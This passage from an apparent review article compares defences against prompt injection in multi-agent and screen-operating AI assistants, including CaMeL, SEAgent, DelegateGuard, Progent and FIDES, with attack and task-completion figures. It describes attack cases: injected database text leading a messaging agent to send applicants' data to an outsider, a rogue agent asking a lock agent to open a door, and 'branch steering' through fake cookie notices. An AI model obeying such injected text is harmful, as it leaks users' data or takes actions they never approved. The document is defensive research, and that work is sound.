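When an assistant gives part of a task to another agent, limits on each agent may not hold for the group. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three CaMeL agents to send a summary of some job applicants to a colleague named Julie. The first agent coordinated the work, the second read the applicant database and the third sent messages. Hostile text in the database passed through the first two agents without changing their plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its instructions to the messaging agent, which treated them as a user's request and sent the applicants' details to an outsider as well as to Julie.

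The researchers proved that this weakness exists in any group of two or more agents where one reads untrusted data and the agents are flexible enough to pass results on. In such a group, some request will let outside text change the group's plan. Their solution sends instructions and data between agents separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. This stopped the remaining attacks in their test but lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average. A phone assistant would need similar protection if it passed work to an app's own agent, as it would have to under WeChat's agent-to-agent access.

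Ji and colleagues address a wider range of attacks with SEAgent, published in January 2026. It applies mandatory access control, a system of central rules that individual programs can't waive. The researchers define privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set needed for the user's request. Since nobody can list that set in advance, SEAgent approximates it with rules about where information has travelled:

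1. Before use, someone labels each tool, agent and database. Labels record, for example, whether a tool's output is trustworthy and how sensitive its actions are.
2. During a task, SEAgent draws a graph showing which agents and tools have passed information to which others.
3. When an agent proposes an action, SEAgent searches the graph for forbidden paths. One rule bars unverified outside information from leading to a sensitive change. If no rule matches, the action goes ahead.

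In a case study of SEAgent, a user installs an unknown developer's search agent, which secretly asks the home's lock agent to open the front door. The lock agent is allowed to open the door, so it would become a confused deputy. SEAgent refuses the request because it finds a path from an unverified agent to a sensitive tool. The researchers did not measure a success rate for such attacks.

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent against hostile text in tool results and in databases that agents search. It blocked every such attack on the AgentDojo benchmark, where 39.1 per cent had succeeded against an unprotected agent. They used a different benchmark, API-Bank, to measure how much SEAgent interfered with ordinary tasks. With its memory component running, the share of correct tool calls fell from 73.0 to 68.3 per cent overall, and from 74.4 to 50.0 per cent in tasks that needed two tools. Without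 that component, SEAgent mistook two harmless tasks for attacks after the agent read Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in real use, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this would also let through hostile text added there.

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, October 2026) limits the authority an agent passes on. In its example, a user wants a summary of a confidential contract, and one agent coordinates the work while another formats the result.

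1. A trusted program turns the user's request into a capability. It names the holder, the purpose, the kinds of data, the permitted operations, the permitted destinations and how many more times agents may pass it on.
2. The coordinating agent creates a narrower capability for the formatting agent, which may transform the summary and send it to the user.
3. Code outside the models checks each action against every item in the capability.
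4. If hostile text in the contract leads the formatting agent to contact an outside server, the code refuses, because the server isn't among the permitted destinations.
5. If the user cancels the task, every capability derived from the original stops working.

For data kinds L, operations O, destinations S and remaining passes d, the rule for creating a new capability is

L(new) ⊆ L(old), O(new) ⊆ O(old), S(new) ⊆ S(old), d(new) < d(old).

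The researchers wrote 45 attacks on five office tasks. When they tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in multi-turn conversations, data leaked in 38 cases without DelegateGuard and in nine with it. The agents also completed all 45 harmless versions of the tasks. All nine leaks happened in code review, where the agent had to post a comment that outsiders could read and could be misled into including a secret.

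Tran-Truong and colleagues proved that no check of this kind can prevent such leaks. The check doesn't examine content, so it can't distinguish a harmless comment from one containing a secret, and if it allows the first it must also allow the second. Text messages to outsiders pose the same problem on a phone. The researchers recommend adding a content check, but the content monitor they tried blocked four of five legitimate transmissions.

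### Comparing the results

The table gives attack success and completed work without and with each design.

| Design and study | Attack success | Completed work | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, Peters-Gill and colleagues | 12.9% → 0.2% (multi-agent AgentDojo) | 21.6 points lower (112 other tasks) | Developers must describe each tool's output in advance |
| CaMeL, *The Devil is in the Context* | 17.5% → 2.5% (new cases) | 27.5% with CaMeL | None given |
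| FIDES, Costa and colleagues | 152 successes → 0 (AgentDojo) | 84% → 50% (AgentDojo) | Extra model calls |
| Progent, Shi and colleagues | 39.9% → 1.0% (AgentDojo) | Little change (AgentDojo) | 6% of policy updates need approval |
| SEAgent, Ji and colleagues | 39.1% → 0% (AgentDojo) | 73.0% → 68.3% (API-Bank) | About a third more text for the model to process |
| DelegateGuard, Tran-Truong and colleagues | 84% → 20% (own test) | All 45 harmless tasks completed | One or two microseconds per check |

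The rows can't be used to rank the designs because the researchers used different models, and even the AgentDojo figures come from different versions, attacks and settings. SEAgent's figures for attacks and completed work come from separate benchmarks, so they don't show how much AgentDojo work it would have blocked while stopping every attack.

AgentDojo's attacks are also becoming too easy to resist, so the benchmark can no longer show how much outside limits would help a current assistant. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, and a recent model in *The Devil is in the Context* resisted every older case with no defence. The large reductions in the table therefore come mostly from older models or, for DelegateGuard, from a small one. Outside limits remain useful because attackers who adapt still succeed against some newer models, as Anthropic's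 coding tests showed.

### Who writes the rules

Enforcement code can work as designed and still allow attacks if the permissions are wrong. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one "convenience" destination outside the company to DelegateGuard's permissions, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, although the enforcement code hadn't changed. Some other mistakes, such as leaving out the permission to send, blocked every legitimate task.

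Researchers have proposed different ways to reduce the work of labeling data. Ji and colleagues had a language model suggest labels, which people then corrected. Costa and colleagues use an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it. A phone could use the same method for text messages. DelegateGuard takes its labels from the software that connects it to each data store, and requires confirmation before adding an outside destination.

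Progent has a language model write the policies. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that handwritten policies are prone to error, and that having a model update them creates a new weakness because the protection then depends on how the model's instructions are worded. It recommends using a separate model for the updates. Progent's solver partly addresses this objection, since any permission added by hostile text shows up as an addition.

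Someone still has to judge the addition. Progent needed approval for only 6 per cent of policy updates, which should make people less likely to approve requests out of habit. But the reviewers of Progent's policies had the task of removing bad rules, and a phone owner in a hurry may be less careful.

### Tasks that depend on what a message says

An owner who says "do whatever Anna's email asks" gives the planning model almost no information to plan with. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right actions depend on text the agent has yet to read. The actions depend on such text in 5 per cent of the office tasks and 10 per cent of the travel tasks, but in about 43 per cent of the Slack tasks and 44 per cent of the banking tasks. Many banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions. FIDES deliberately blocks most of these tasks, because hostile instructions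 in the file would look the same as genuine ones.

The designers reply that a system can let a little information through, as FIDES does with a yes-or-no answer and Progent does when someone approves a new permission. This helps if the owner can say beforehand what kind of action is acceptable. They also reply that stronger models complete more of the tasks a policy allows. FIDES completed 68 per cent of travel tasks under its policies with OpenAI's o1 model, compared with 41 per cent with GPT-4o. A stronger model can write better plans and use hidden variables more reliably, but it can't complete a task that the policy forbids.

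### Clicks, screenshots and real operating systems

These designs work best with structured function calls. A call to send a message names the recipient and the text, so code can check both. Simulated input gives the code only a position on the screen, and a tap there might open a photo or delete it. A screenshot also mixes the owner's data, the app's buttons and a stranger's words in one image, with no reliable record of where each part came from. Shi and colleagues say Progent doesn't cover agents that work through graphical interfaces.

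*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL and FIDES to OSWorld, where agents operate programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice on a full desktop operating system. In the CaMeL version, the planning model writes the whole plan without seeing the screen. As the agent follows the plan, a second model describes each screen, and the agent checks that the description matches the plan before it clicks or types. Because so much can vary on screen, a typical plan had 41 tool calls, compared with five on AgentDojo, and about half its steps were alternatives that the agent never used.

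With CaMeL and one attempt at each task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed only 28 per cent of 109 tasks that it had completed without the separation. The paper's headline figure of 57 per cent is the share completed in at least one of five attempts. CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the unprotected agent. FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the whole history back to the planning model at every step.

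The fixed plan prevented outside text from adding actions, but a hostile page could still mislead the model that described the screen and so determine which planned action ran. The researchers call this attack branch steering. For example, a plan may include closing a cookie notice if one appears, and an advertisement can imitate such a notice so that the click opens an attacker's site. As defences, the researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model to check, but some attacks got past both.

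Foerster and colleagues argue that branch steering gives an attacker much less freedom than ordinary prompt injection, and that a person or another program can inspect the plan before it runs. They left out data policies because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could refer to. They suggest that future work translate clicks into named actions. Android's accessibility interface already names many buttons, but the app provides those names, so a hostile app could supply false ones.

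OSWorld is a test environment, not a consumer's computer. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to working agent software, including LangChain and OpenHands, but tested it with simulated accounts. DelegateGuard ran as a separate program with simulated tools. None of these experiments tested a design inside Siri, Gemini or Copilot, or with the permissions those assistants have on a real device.
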